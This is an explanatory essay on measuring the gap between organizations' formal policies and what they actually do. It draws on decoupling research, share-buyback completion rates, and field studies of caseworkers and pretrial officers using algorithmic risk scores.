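# Measuring the gap between formal policy and organizational practice

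## What exactly is being measured when policy and practice differ?

A formal policy is anything an organization has officially adopted, such as a rule, program, treaty, certificate or review procedure. Practice is what the organization's members do, whether or not a policy describes it. The two often differ. A company may announce a spending program and spend little of the money, and a hospital may have a hygiene rule that its night staff ignore. Sociologists of organizations call this difference decoupling, or the policy-practice gap, and have studied it since the 1970s in schools, corporations, charities and police forces. It also matters to auditors and regulators, because much regulation requires organizations to have procedures, and someone has to check whether they are followed.

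### Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organizations have departments, rules and job descriptions partly because laws, professions, courts and public opinion define what a proper organization looks like. Organization theorists had long assumed that these parts exist because they coordinate work efficiently. An organization with the expected parts gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as proper and deserving of support. Legitimacy brings money and protection from blame, even if the parts do nothing for the work. For example, No Smoking signs protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the ban, and economic forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody reads them.

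The formal structures that outsiders expect also hinder an organization's work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. Enforcing every rule strictly would disrupt the work and put the inconsistencies on record. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations therefore shield daily work from the formal structure by delegating to professionals, keeping goals vague and turning inspection into ceremony.

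Meyer and Rowan predicted that organizations of this kind would try to minimize evaluation by their own managers and by outsiders, and that accrediting agencies and boards would often go along. Information about results becomes scarce. Hospitals, for example, keep track of treating patients but avoid data on cure rates. If the prediction is right, the records an auditor can get most easily are poor evidence of what people do.

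The 1977 article was a work of theory, with illustrations and proposals for tests, and field studies came later. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews several, including a study of a radical reform at Swedish Rail. Managers there expected near chaos but found that the reform had barely affected rail traffic or the supervisors who ran it. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines large American corporations that adopted share-buyback programs, some of which remained largely symbolic. Case studies like the Swedish one show that gaps exist but not how common they are.

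A gap between policy and practice is not evidence that anyone intended it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan as defining decoupling as a deliberate disconnection between structure and practice. But Meyer and Rowan also stressed good faith, and called the confidence that holds such organizations together "in no way fraudulent". In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) examined intention directly, using 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressure let policy and practice diverge in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally. It seems safer to measure the gap first and gather separate evidence about intention.

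A policy can also fail after people have faithfully carried it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a gap between means and ends, and argued that it is now more prevalent and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. They argued that growing demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies require, even where nobody knows whether the required activity works. They expected this to produce ever more complicated internal structures, permanent reform and a diversion of resources from core goals. A university, for instance, can run a system for monitoring teaching quality exactly as written while knowing that the system measures quality poorly. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) makes the same distinction for corporate responsibility, between companies that make superficial efforts to look sustainable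 and companies that sincerely try but fail to help the environment. Bromley and Powell based their claim about prevalence on a review of existing research, so it is best taken as an informed judgment rather than a count.

### Four separate measurements

Researchers can measure at least four things about a formal policy: whether the organization adopted it, whether members carried it out, whether doing so changed any decisions, and whether those changes improved outcomes.

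In an invented example, a benefits office uses software to score each application for housing support and recommend whether to pay or refuse. The office's policy requires a caseworker to review each case before the decision goes out. In one month the software makes 1,000 recommendations.

To measure adoption, an auditor looks for the written rule, the date it took effect, the cases it covers, and any training or staff time that came with it. This check takes little effort, usually gives a yes-or-no answer, and establishes that someone with authority approved the text.

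To measure implementation, the auditor divides the number of reviews carried out by the number promised. The office promised 1,000 reviews. Caseworkers ticked the "reviewed" box in 980 cases, which gives an implementation rate of 98 per cent, but the computer's access log shows that they opened the applicant's file in only 600, which gives 60 per cent. Both rates are calculated correctly, but they use different definitions of a review. In the 380 cases where caseworkers ticked the box without opening the file, the tick looks like a ceremonial procedure, one that people perform or record for show and that has no influence on the decision. Even 60 per cent may be too high, because caseworkers may not have read every file they opened.

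Measuring decisions means counting the applications whose outcome changed because a caseworker reviewed them. If the final decision differed from the software's recommendation in 30 of 1,000 cases, the override rate is 3 per cent. That rate is equally consistent with inattentive caseworkers and with accurate software.

*Outcomes.* The office exists to give people what the law entitles them to, so the auditor needs an independent way to tell whether decisions are correct, such as having experts re-examine the 30 files. Suppose the experts find that 18 of the changes corrected an error and 12 introduced one. The review requirement has then increased the month's correct decisions by a net 6 in 1,000, which the 98 per cent figure does not show. The office has to weigh that gain against the caseworkers' time and the applicants' wait.

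Good outcomes are also weak evidence that people are following the policy. If the software is right 99 times in 100, applicants will mostly get correct decisions even in an office where nobody reviews them.

The gap between one level and the next can be large. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) reports interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly sampled charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic plans, which set out an organization's goals and how it will reach them. Ninety-three charities had a plan or were writing their first, and the researchers could code 80 of those interviews in detail. In 24 of the 80 (30 per cent), the plan existed but did not alter daily work. In 49 (61 per cent), planning had become part of the routine. A survey that asked only about adoption would have put all of these charities in one group.

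The researchers excluded 13 charities whose directors knew, or would say, too little about the plan, and one would expect unused plans to be common in that group. If all 13 plans were unused, the share of unused plans would be 37 of 93, or 40 per cent. The findings also rest almost entirely on what directors said about their own organizations. The 61 per cent figure measures only implementation. Bromley and colleagues labelled those cases "symbolic implementation" because the link between planning and a charity's mission is often unclear, but they did not test whether the plans helped the people the charities serve.

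The same interviews suggest that practice should not be inferred from motive, because organizations do use many of the policies they adopt to satisfy outsiders. In 71 of the 80 charities, the director gave what the researchers called an opportunistic reason for planning, meaning a pressing short-term need, often to show a funder a plan. At most 9 charities lacked such a reason, so at least 40 of the 49 that planned routinely must have had one.

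A large experiment examined the step from implementation to outcomes in community policing, a set of practices for building trust between citizens and police and for involving citizens in public safety. According to Research Live's *On the beat*, the researchers worked with six police agencies in areas with a combined population of about nine million, and randomly assigned areas to either community policing or a control group. The resulting analysis, *Community Policing Does Not Build Citizen Trust in Police or Reduce Crime*, reports that implementation was mixed, that relations between citizens and police mostly did not improve, and that crime did not fall. Perhaps community policing does not work in these places without deeper reforms first, as the researchers suggest, or perhaps the police did too little of it to give it a fair test. Telling these explanations apart would require a good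 measurement of implementation in each place.

### Innocent explanations

Suppose an auditor establishes that the benefits office reviews 60 per cent of cases, not the 100 per cent its policy requires. The auditor has to rule out some ordinary explanations before calling the policy a sham.

One reason policy and practice differ is delay. An office that adopted a rule in March may still be training people in April. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 1992 study by Edelman of organizations that responded to American equal-employment law by creating structures that had little to do with daily practice. Over time the structures changed practice, partly because the people hired to staff them tried to do their jobs. An auditor who visited only once, early on, would have recorded the gap as permanent. Measuring again later helps avoid this mistake.

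A lack of money or staff can also explain the gap. The head of an infertility support group told Bromley and colleagues that her organization had made ambitious plans and then realized it could not afford to hire anyone; the plans "were just fantasies". In the benefits office, if a proper review takes half an hour, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours. Two caseworkers with 150 hours each can complete only 600. The 60 per cent is then the most the staffing allows, and whoever set the budget, rather than the caseworkers, has to explain the shortfall. Whether or not that person has a good excuse, the remaining applicants' files stay unopened.

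Some variation in practice is legitimate discretion. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that a mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room and that a standard treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Many policies let staff adjust for such cases. A caseworker who spends one minute on a simple renewal and an hour on a disputed claim may be following the review policy well, even though the difference in time looks inconsistent. The auditor should compare conduct with what the policy permits, which usually means reading a sample of the departures and the reasons caseworkers gave for them.

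Finally, the policy may be too vague for anyone to tell whether it was followed. If the rule asks for "appropriate review", nobody can compute an implementation rate until someone decides what counts, and two honest auditors could report 98 and 60 per cent for the same month. Even trained researchers with a shared protocol can disagree. When two members of Bromley's team coded the same interviews, they agreed completely on how often the charities planned, but only 74 per cent of the time on what became of the plans. It helps to settle the definition before counting, or to publish the rate under each reading. Vagueness can also be deliberate, and Meyer and Rowan listed ambiguous goals among the devices organizations use to keep their work from being evaluated.

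### When practice runs ahead of policy

A gap also exists when an organization does more than its written policy requires. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) studied this in a national panel of American police agencies, whose community policing outsiders can observe directly. Agencies that used the practices more were more likely to have formal policies on them, but the link was weaker where agencies faced conflicting outside demands. Desai explains the weaker link by arguing that a written commitment raises expectations, so an agency that wants the freedom to drop a practice later has a reason not to write it down.

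An audit that starts from the rulebook will miss practices that no rule requires. If caseworkers in a benefits office telephone every applicant before a refusal, even though the policy doesn't require it, a checklist based on that policy will not record the calls or detect when they stop.

### Terms for cause and effect

An auditor can measure adoption and implementation by finding documents and counting events. Claims about decisions and outcomes are causal and need a few more terms.

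A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the policy, algorithm or reviewer had been absent or different. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from comparable cases. The policing experiment used control areas for this. Because community policing was assigned at random, the two groups of areas should have been alike on average in everything else. Researchers also need to specify which counterfactual they mean. The benefits office could be compared with software that decides alone or with caseworkers who decide without software, and whether human review looks good may depend on the comparison.

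*Selection* is the distortion that arises when organizations that adopt a policy already differ from those that do not. The charities with strategic plans were larger than the rest, had more paid staff and more often received foundation grants. If they also served more people, their size and money could explain the difference even if the plans had no effect.

A *natural experiment* is an event or rule outside the researcher's control that changes one factor for some cases and not for comparable others. Suppose the law required human review only for claims above 500 euros. Claims of 495 and 505 euros would be much alike except that a caseworker must look at the larger one, so a difference in their outcomes would probably be due to the review. The comparison is unreliable if something else changes at 500 euros, or if applicants learn to claim 499.

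*Reactivity* is a change in behaviour that measurement causes. Once caseworkers hear that an auditor is counting opened files, they can open every file. This raises the implementation rate from 60 per cent to 100, but the applicants may be no better off.

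## How do you compare what was announced with what was carried out?

Researchers can calculate an implementation rate for share buybacks because they can count both what a company announced and what it did. In a buyback program, the board authorizes managers to buy up to a stated number of the company's own shares, usually on the open market, and the company announces the program. Managers then decide when and how much to buy, and they may buy nothing.

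In the late 1980s, large investors were pressing American companies to show that managers served shareholders. A buyback returns spare cash to shareholders, so managers cannot spend it on ill-judged acquisitions or perks. Managers therefore had a reason to announce a buyback program without carrying it out. Westphal and Zajac tried to explain which companies followed through. They studied the years 1985 to 1991, using the 412 companies on the 1985 *Forbes* and *Fortune* 500 lists that had complete data. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

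### The implementation rate

Westphal and Zajac calculated a rate for each plan in each year:

Implementation rate = shares bought back during the year ÷ shares still available for repurchase under the plan that year

Suppose a board authorizes the purchase of 10 million shares. The company buys 2 million in the first year, a rate of 20 per cent. In the second year it buys another 2 million, which is 25 per cent of the remaining 8 million. It buys none after that. Adding the yearly rates would give 45 per cent, which is too high because the denominator shrank after the first year. The company has bought 4 million of the 10 million shares, or 40 per cent.

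The researchers described earlier plans, and plans at other companies, with a decoupling score, which is one minus the fraction of the planned shares that the company bought. The company in the example scores 0.6. A company that completes its plan scores 0, and one that buys nothing scores 1. For each company, the researchers also averaged the scores of the companies it had ties to. If a company shares directors with two others that scored 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.35.

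In an average year with a plan outstanding, companies bought 9 per cent of the shares still available under it. At that pace, a company would buy about 38 per cent of the shares in its plan in five years. This roughly agrees with the companies' earlier buybacks, in which they bought an average of about 43 per cent of the shares (a decoupling score of 0.57).

### Why the analysis had two stages

A company can fail to carry out a plan only if it has adopted one, so any study of implementation leaves out the companies that never did. If companies with powerful chief executives are more likely to adopt plans, a pattern found among adopters may not hold for large companies in general.

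Westphal and Zajac dealt with this using a Heckman selection model. The first stage estimated how likely each company was to adopt a plan, based on 2,652 company-years, including those in which a company adopted nothing. The second stage covered only adopters and predicted how much of the plan they carried out, using the first-stage estimate as an extra variable.

The correction depends on the first stage, and works best when that stage includes a factor that affects adoption but has no separate effect on implementation. The researchers added the time between a company's previous adoptions and the number of plans it had adopted in the past ten years. Either variable could plausibly affect implementation too. For example, a company may announce a new plan every year because it finishes each one quickly.

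### Who carried out less

Westphal and Zajac expected chief executives with more power over their boards to carry out less of an announced buyback. Their index of power combined how long the chief executive had served relative to the directors, what share of the board was appointed after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also expected managers to learn from their own or other companies' experience that they could leave a plan unexecuted without much trouble. They therefore included earlier buybacks and long-term incentive plans, which reward executives for meeting performance goals over several years, in their analysis.

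These are the estimates from their basic model. A negative number means that the company carried out less of its buyback.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chief executive's power over the board | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Buyback decoupling at companies sharing a director | −0.020 | 0.007 |
| Buyback decoupling at companies linked through a financial institution's board | −0.016 | 0.008 |
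| Incentive-plan decoupling at companies sharing a director | −0.018 | 0.007 |
| The company's own earlier buyback decoupling | −0.008 | 0.005 |
| The company's own earlier incentive-plan decoupling | −0.010 | 0.005 |

The outcome is a fraction of the available shares, so a coefficient of −0.020 means 2 percentage points a year. The model predicts a rate 2 points lower for a company tied to boards that bought none of their shares than for one tied to boards that bought all of them. That is a sizeable difference against an average of 9 per cent, although few companies would be at either extreme.

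The estimate for the chief executive's power is much smaller. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index lowers the predicted rate by about 0.4 points. The raw correlation between power and implementation of −0.22 would imply a drop of about 3 points, so the size of this effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Power seems to matter more in combination with ties. In the fullest model, moving from fully implementing to non-implementing contacts lowers the rate by 2.2 points under a chief executive of average power, and by about 3.5 points under one a standard deviation more powerful.

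Evidence on whether a company's past behavior predicts its buyback implementation is mixed. Unused incentive plans predicted lower implementation in every version of the model, but earlier unexecuted buybacks did so on their own in only one of the four versions. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the expected direction to count as significant.

I think the ties are the more interesting result, but they could have another explanation, since companies that share directors may resemble each other in ways that affect buybacks. The researchers controlled for industry, size and several measures of financial condition, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

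### Incentive plans that paid nothing

Some companies left shareholder-friendly incentive plans unused, as they did buybacks. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted such plans but made little or no use of them. This was more common where chief executives were powerful or past performance was poor. Later adopters also seemed more interested in appearances than early adopters were. In their 2001 article, Westphal and Zajac reported that companies granted no shares under 54 per cent of the plans.

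The gap is unusually easy to see with incentive plans, because a company either makes grants under its plan or does not. But this yes-or-no measure is crude and ignores the size of the grants. A company counts as implementing its plan whether grants make up 2 per cent of the chief executive's pay or 93 per cent, and both occurred.

*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined how investors responded to 197 incentive plans. Companies made no grants under 102 of them. Delay does not seem to be the reason, because the researchers looked for grants through the end of the study period, and every company that made any had done so when it adopted the plan.

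They then calculated excess returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given its risk and the market's movement. Investors rewarded adoption about equally whether or not any grants followed. Over the two days ending when the company mailed the announcement to shareholders, excess returns averaged 2.13 per cent for the unused plans and 1.85 per cent for the plans with grants. Over an 11-day window, they averaged 1.79 per cent for the unused plans and 2.12 per cent for the plans with grants.

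The wording of the announcement made more difference. Some companies said the plan would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Among companies that did not use their plans, those that gave this explanation had a two-day excess return of 2.83 per cent, compared with 1.37 per cent for those that did not.

Companies typically announced a plan and its first grants in the same document, so a careful reader could have told the plans apart by noticing which ones lacked grants. The excess return on unused plans was also still positive after more than a year, which suggests that investors had not later corrected the price, though a window that long picks up a lot of unrelated news.

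Adopting a plan without using it may have had a further benefit for chief executives. Companies that had done so in the previous three years had about 56 per cent lower odds of separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair, a reform that large investors wanted. This is a correlation, and companies with weak boards might be more likely both to leave plans unused and to keep the two jobs together.

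Investors' reactions to buybacks followed a similar pattern. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarizes later work by the same two researchers on 860 buyback plans announced by 463 companies between 1980 and 1994. The price reaction turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s and kept growing even as companies carried out less of what they announced. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat outsiders' approval, even when they have money at stake, as evidence of implementation.

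### Other reasons for not buying

Showing that a company did not buy the shares does not by itself show that the program was symbolic. Announcing a buyback gives the company an option to buy but no obligation, as Simkovic points out in *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases* (2009). The announced number is a maximum, and companies usually warn that purchases will depend on market conditions, so a company that buys only 40 per cent of that number breaks no promise in the legal sense.

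The most innocent explanation is that the share price rose after the announcement. Managers often announce a buyback because they think the shares are too cheap. Investors take the announcement as a sign that managers know something good, and the price rises, by about 3 per cent on average in the studies that Simkovic reviews. If the price reaches what managers consider a fair value, they no longer have that reason to buy, though they may have been sincere when they announced the program.

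Some later evidence fits this account. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Choubdaran Varnosfaderani argues that managers weigh the immediate cost of buying against how long they expect the shares to remain undervalued. Using regulatory filings from 2004 to 2019, he finds that companies with low completion rates beat analysts' forecasts in the two years after the announcement. We would expect this if managers had good news coming and could wait for the price to correct.

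The results for the 1980s give less support to the idea that companies abandoned buybacks mainly because share prices rose. If that were the main reason, companies whose shares had done well should have bought back noticeably less. But when Westphal and Zajac controlled for each company's share return in the previous year, the coefficient was close to zero. A yearly return is a crude measure for this purpose, though, because prices can correct within days.

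Finance scholars have also proposed two less innocent explanations. Under the false-signalling hypothesis, managers announce a buyback they do not intend to carry out, so that they can sell their own shares while the price is high. Simkovic cites a study by Chou and Lin of announcements between 1993 and 1998 in which a brief rise of about 3 per cent was followed by abnormal losses of almost 11 per cent. He doubts that such crude manipulation is common, because regulators police insider trading heavily.

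Under the bargain-repurchase hypothesis, managers abandon some of the programs they announce to keep investors unsure whether they will buy. If they carried out every program, each announcement would push the price up before they could buy. The uncertainty keeps the shares cheaper for when managers do want them. This benefits shareholders who hold on, including managers with shares or options, at the expense of those who sell at the low price. The hypothesis therefore explains unexecuted programs in a way that has little to do with satisfying demands for good governance.

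The stock-market crash of October 1987 led to a clearer case of companies announcing buybacks they did not intend to make. Simkovic reports that many companies announced large buybacks after the crash, then assured credit-rating agencies that they would not carry them out. Financial researchers often exclude the last quarter of 1987 as unrepresentative. Stephens and Weisbach, whose study Simkovic relies on, left out 995 programs from that quarter and covered 944 others announced between 1981 and 1990. Westphal and Zajac included the quarter in the period for which they counted 544 plans. They report that adding controls for individual years did not change their results, but this check supports their comparisons between companies more than their figure for the overall level of implementation.

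Westphal and Zajac accept that a lawsuit, a price war or an unexpected research project could also stop a buyback. They argue that such events are unrelated to the chief executive's power and the board's ties, and so could not produce the associations they found. I find this persuasive for the associations, but such events still lower the average rate at which companies carry out buybacks, so that average cannot be used to measure the share of programs adopted for show.

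### What happened when disclosure became mandatory

Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose how many of their shares they had actually bought back. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, then required them to state in their quarterly reports how many shares they had bought each month, the average price, and how much they could still buy under the program.

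For 20 months, Simkovic followed 365 programs announced in 2004. On average, companies completed 80.3 per cent of the announced amount, compared with 62.6 per cent in Stephens and Weisbach's data for 1981 to 1990. Completion rates were higher across the whole distribution. The figures below give the percentage of companies that had passed each completion threshold about 19 months after the announcement.

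| Share of announced amount bought | Announced 1981–1990 | Announced 2004 |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than 1 per cent | 89.3 | 97.5 |
| More than 20 per cent | 76.9 | 90.4 |
| More than 50 per cent | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| 100 per cent or more | 41.3 | 59.9 |

Simkovic concluded that the rule had made announcements more reliable. That is plausible, because a company that must publish its purchases every quarter can no longer abandon a program quietly. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the two periods also differ in other ways.

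The measurement method changed along with the rule. For the 1980s, Stephens and Weisbach had to estimate purchases from monthly falls in the number of shares outstanding. If a company bought 1 million shares and issued 400,000 to employees in the same month, they would have recorded only 600,000. Simkovic had the companies' own purchase figures. Some of the increase from 62.6 to 80.3 per cent may therefore come from better data.

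He answers this with a second earlier study, by Bhattacharya and Dittmar, whose method tends to overstate purchases. They still found lower completion than Stephens and Weisbach, with 18 per cent of companies buying nothing within four years. Their data run to 1995 and show completion falling over time, which also makes it harder to explain the 2004 figures as the continuation of an old trend. This is a good but incomplete reply, because neither study covers 1996 to 2003, when the trend could have reversed.

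Missing data are another concern. Simkovic began with 510 announcements and dropped 91 because the company's filings were unavailable or lacked the required disclosures. Companies that failed to report purchases may well have made fewer of them. If none of the 91 bought any shares, average completion would fall from 80 to about 64 per cent, almost the same as in the 1980s. The true figure is probably well above that, but the exclusions are large enough to affect the result.

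A company can also raise its completion rate by announcing smaller programs. Bonaime (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior*, found that completion rates rose after the rule and that companies announced significantly fewer and slightly smaller programs. A company that used to announce 10 million shares and buy 6 million had a rate of 60 per cent. If it now announces 7.5 million and still buys 6 million, its rate is 80 per cent, but shareholders receive no more cash than before. The announcement has become more informative, which was part of the regulator's aim.

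Both researchers found an increase, so disclosure probably contributed to it, but Simkovic's design cannot show how much. A stronger test would measure purchases the same way before and after 2004, and compare companies under the new rule with similar companies whose disclosure duties stayed the same.

Yamaguchi (2021) found in *Inflexibility of Share Repurchases* that investors could take a high completion rate for repurchase programs as a negative signal. Returns on the announcement of a completed program were lower when the company did not authorize a new one at the same time.

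### When the method works

An implementation rate requires a promise that can be counted, such as a number of shares, rather than a general one such as "a commitment to shareholder value". Anyone scoring AI companies on their public commitments has to make the same distinction. The auditor also needs to know whether the number is a target, like a promised budget, or a ceiling, like an overdraft limit, because using 40 per cent of it is a shortfall only if it is a target.

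The comparison also needs a deadline. Buyback announcements often don't set one, so the completion rate depends on when the researcher stops counting. The companies in Simkovic's sample had bought 20.5 per cent of the announced amount after one month, 52.8 per cent after seven and 69.3 per cent after twelve. When the organization sets no deadline, the researcher has to choose one and check whether a different choice would change the conclusion. Westphal and Zajac used five years and got similar results with shorter periods.

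Finally, whoever made the promise should not control the record of whether it was carried out. If disclosure is voluntary, companies that kept their promises have more reason to disclose. Britain's disclosure rules allowed Andriosopoulos, Andriosopoulos and Hoque to measure completion accurately without relying on voluntary disclosure (*Information disclosure, CEO overconfidence, and share buyback completion rates*, 2013). American companies still compile their own purchase figures under the 2004 rule, but the law requires them to report those figures in a fixed format. In the benefits office, the computer's access log is closer to an independent record than the caseworkers' ticks, provided the people under review cannot edit it.

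## What can an observer inside an organization see that its records cannot show?

The computer log in a benefits office can show that a caseworker opened an applicant's file at 10.14 and closed it at 10.16. The caseworker may have spent that time checking the applicant's income against the rules, or taking a phone call. The log doesn't record which, or what caseworkers say to each other about a difficult case, or why they agree with the software, but an observer in the office can often find out.

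In ethnography, a researcher spends days or months where the work happens, watching people do it, asking them about it and reading the documents they use. Many studies of life inside organizations rely mostly or entirely on interviews, which are weaker evidence of practice. A caseworker who says "I always read the file" may be remembering only the days when they were careful.

### Following a procedure from document to desk

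An observer first needs permission, usually from managers, who may choose which shifts the observer sees, withhold case files, or ask to approve the findings. It helps to agree on these terms in writing at the start and to publish them, along with a count of who refused.

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied pretrial officers, who interview people after arrest and advise American courts on whether to release them before trial. She interviewed 74 people and visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails. For the main part of the study, she contacted all 35 pretrial agencies in Virginia and spoke to workers from 22. If the agencies with the worst habits were the least willing to talk, her interviews make practice look better than it is.

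Once access is settled, the observer picks one procedure, reads what the document requires, and traces each step to the person who carries it out. In Virginia, the document is a risk assessment manual. Under it, officers calculate a recommendation to release or detain a defendant by adding up points for a set of attributes, converting the total into a risk level, and combining that level with the type of charge.

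At the desk, officers decide what the attributes mean. One attribute is employment, which the training defines as working 20 hours a week or caring for a child or another relative. An officer told Riley that he cared whether a job structured a person's time, and did not care about tax forms. He might count a cash-in-hand worker as employed, while a stricter colleague might not. The database would then hold two scores for the same facts, with nothing to indicate why.

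The assessment also requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers depend on jail staff to bring the defendant to them. Some officers suspected that jail staff reported refusals that had never happened, to avoid arranging interviews. In other cases, staff asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency without explaining why. This can seriously harm defendants, because a judge may take a missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate. Nobody from the pretrial agency was present at those conversations, so the claim that staff invented refusals is only a suspicion. An observer could test it by spending a week in the cell block and counting offers and refusals.

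While watching, the observer writes down what people do and say, with times, and keeps this separate from any interpretation. For example, "Opened the file, scrolled to the end, ticked the box, 40 seconds" is an observation, while "Did not care about the applicant" is an interpretation that another observer might reject. Recordings are better than notes because other people can review them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of meetings, which is rare in research on how officials use algorithms.

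The observer then compares what they saw with the official record for the same cases. Suppose the benefits office's record lists 50 reviews as complete, but the observer saw caseworkers skip the file in 20 of them. Those 20 are enough to show that the record is wrong, although with only 50 cases, even a fair sample would leave the true implementation rate plausibly between about 45 and 75 per cent.

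The comparison can also reveal work that nobody recorded. A pretrial officer in Virginia may depart from a recommendation but has to give the court a written reason. Many of the workers Riley spoke to said they also intervened informally, in ways they understood to change the assessment's inputs or outputs, and some of these changes left no digital trace. A researcher who counted only the written reasons would miss them. The count might even be low because officers had already adjusted the score to get a recommendation they agreed with.

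By this stage the observer will have a tentative explanation, such as "caseworkers skip the file when the queue is long". The observer then looks for cases that contradict it. They might visit on a quiet day, sit with the caseworker whom colleagues describe as slow and fussy, or ask to see the last application on which someone overruled the software. If caseworkers skip files on quiet days too, the queue is not the explanation.

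Finally, a second person should code some of the same notes or recordings without seeing the first person's results. The disagreements between coders in Bromley's study of charities show why this is necessary. Eiermann and colleagues read the transcripts twice, independently, and used written memos to work through disagreements. Agreement between coders is reassuring, but two people with the same training can make the same mistake. Showing a draft to the people observed can catch factual errors that both coders missed, although those people also have reasons to dispute an unflattering account.

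### Signs of a ceremonial procedure

An observer can only infer from signs that a procedure is ceremonial. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, which the observer has to test.

One sign of a gap between policy and practice is that staff fill in forms afterwards or in batches. If a caseworker completes 40 review forms in ten minutes on a Friday afternoon, the forms cannot have guided the 40 decisions. But the caseworker may have done the reviews properly during the week and left the forms until the end. A surgical team may also go through a safety checklist aloud before the first incision and tick the boxes after the operation. The timestamps look the same whether or not the check took place, so an observer has to be there at the time to see whether it does. Late forms are still poor records, because people fill them in from memory.

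Activity may also rise sharply before an inspection. Suppose caseworkers open 60 per cent of files in most months and 95 per cent in the month before the auditors arrive. They could be trying to impress the auditors or using the visit as a deadline for clearing a backlog. The observer can check whether the extra reviews came early enough to affect decisions. If caseworkers are reviewing applications that the office decided weeks ago, and nobody reopens those decided wrongly, the reviews cannot have affected the outcomes.

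An observer can easily ask caseworkers about their standards for reviewing a file, for example "What would you have to see in this file to reject the recommendation?" If a caseworker answers "payslips that don't match the declared income," the observer can check that answer against real cases. A caseworker who has no answer may be approving everything, but experienced people often recognize a bad case without being able to describe how. The observer should therefore also give caseworkers some old files and ask which ones they would refuse. This is useful even with caseworkers who answer fluently, because they can recite a standard from the training course and never apply it.

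An observer can trace each objection to a software recommendation from the person who raised it to whoever had the power to act on it. If caseworkers objected to 25 recommendations last year and their manager sent all 25 decisions out unchanged, their right to object may have no effect, the objections may have been mistaken, or the manager may have passed them to the software's supplier, who corrected the fault for later applicants. Reviewers can also influence a decision without objecting to it, because caseworkers who worry about being overturned may change the decision before a reviewer sees it. The child welfare caseworkers whom Eiermann and colleagues studied worried in one meeting that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score".

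Environmental certification is a well-known setting for this kind of ceremony. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, and outside auditors certify organizations that meet it. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organizations in Canada and concluded that much of the activity around the standard was ceremonial and only loosely connected to daily work. He relied mainly on interviews. Employees who resent paperwork may exaggerate how useless the system is, and managers responsible for it may overstate its value. Statistical studies are needed to show how certified organizations perform in general.

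### Consulting a risk score without acting on it

The study of child welfare meetings shows what an observer can learn when staff follow a procedure as written. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers read reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. The county introduced software that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The software calculates the score from 460 items in past child welfare and public benefits records. It uses nothing from the new report, so a description of a fresh injury has no effect on the score.

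As part of a larger experiment, the county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and it agreed to film the meetings. It filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. They cover 207 reports, or referrals, at an average of about 12 minutes per referral.

The teams reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed it until they reached an assessment. The teams with access to the score looked at it only after that, and were supposed to factor it into their final decision. Because the caseworkers had already said what they would do without the score, the transcript gives a researcher a rough counterfactual for each case, which the county's record of final decisions does not.

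Eiermann and colleagues report that caseworkers followed the protocol closely. An auditor who checked only whether teams had looked at the available scores would probably have found a high implementation rate. The transcripts show that what happened next depended on the score.

When a high or low score matched the team's view, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on to the next referral. They said the score "makes sense" or that their work was "done". The researchers found no instance of anyone criticizing a score that agreed with the team.

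Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another called middling scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which ranged from less than 5 per cent, for scores below 9, to 35 per cent, for a score of 20. A team could have picked a percentage above which it would investigate. The caseworkers never discussed the percentages, possibly because the score was more prominent on the screen, or because the percentages differ little in the middle of the scale.

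Teams gave the most attention to extreme scores that contradicted their own judgment, but caseworkers mostly discussed these scores to explain why the software was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past and to particular factors such as alcohol, and that it could not take account of circumstances. Some of these arguments were good. For example, teams decided not to open four new investigations because the families were already in contact with social workers or the parents already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

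Other arguments rested on a mistake about how the software worked. Caseworkers could see parents' court records and often cited them to explain a score, but the software did not use parents' criminal records. One caseworker expected a high score because of a parent's involvement with the criminal justice system, and another thought a score was probably low because the only history was a drink-driving charge. Every team member had been through three hours of compulsory training, though some admitted that they had not read the materials. An auditor who found this out could recommend better training, but one who saw only the record of final decisions would have no reason to.

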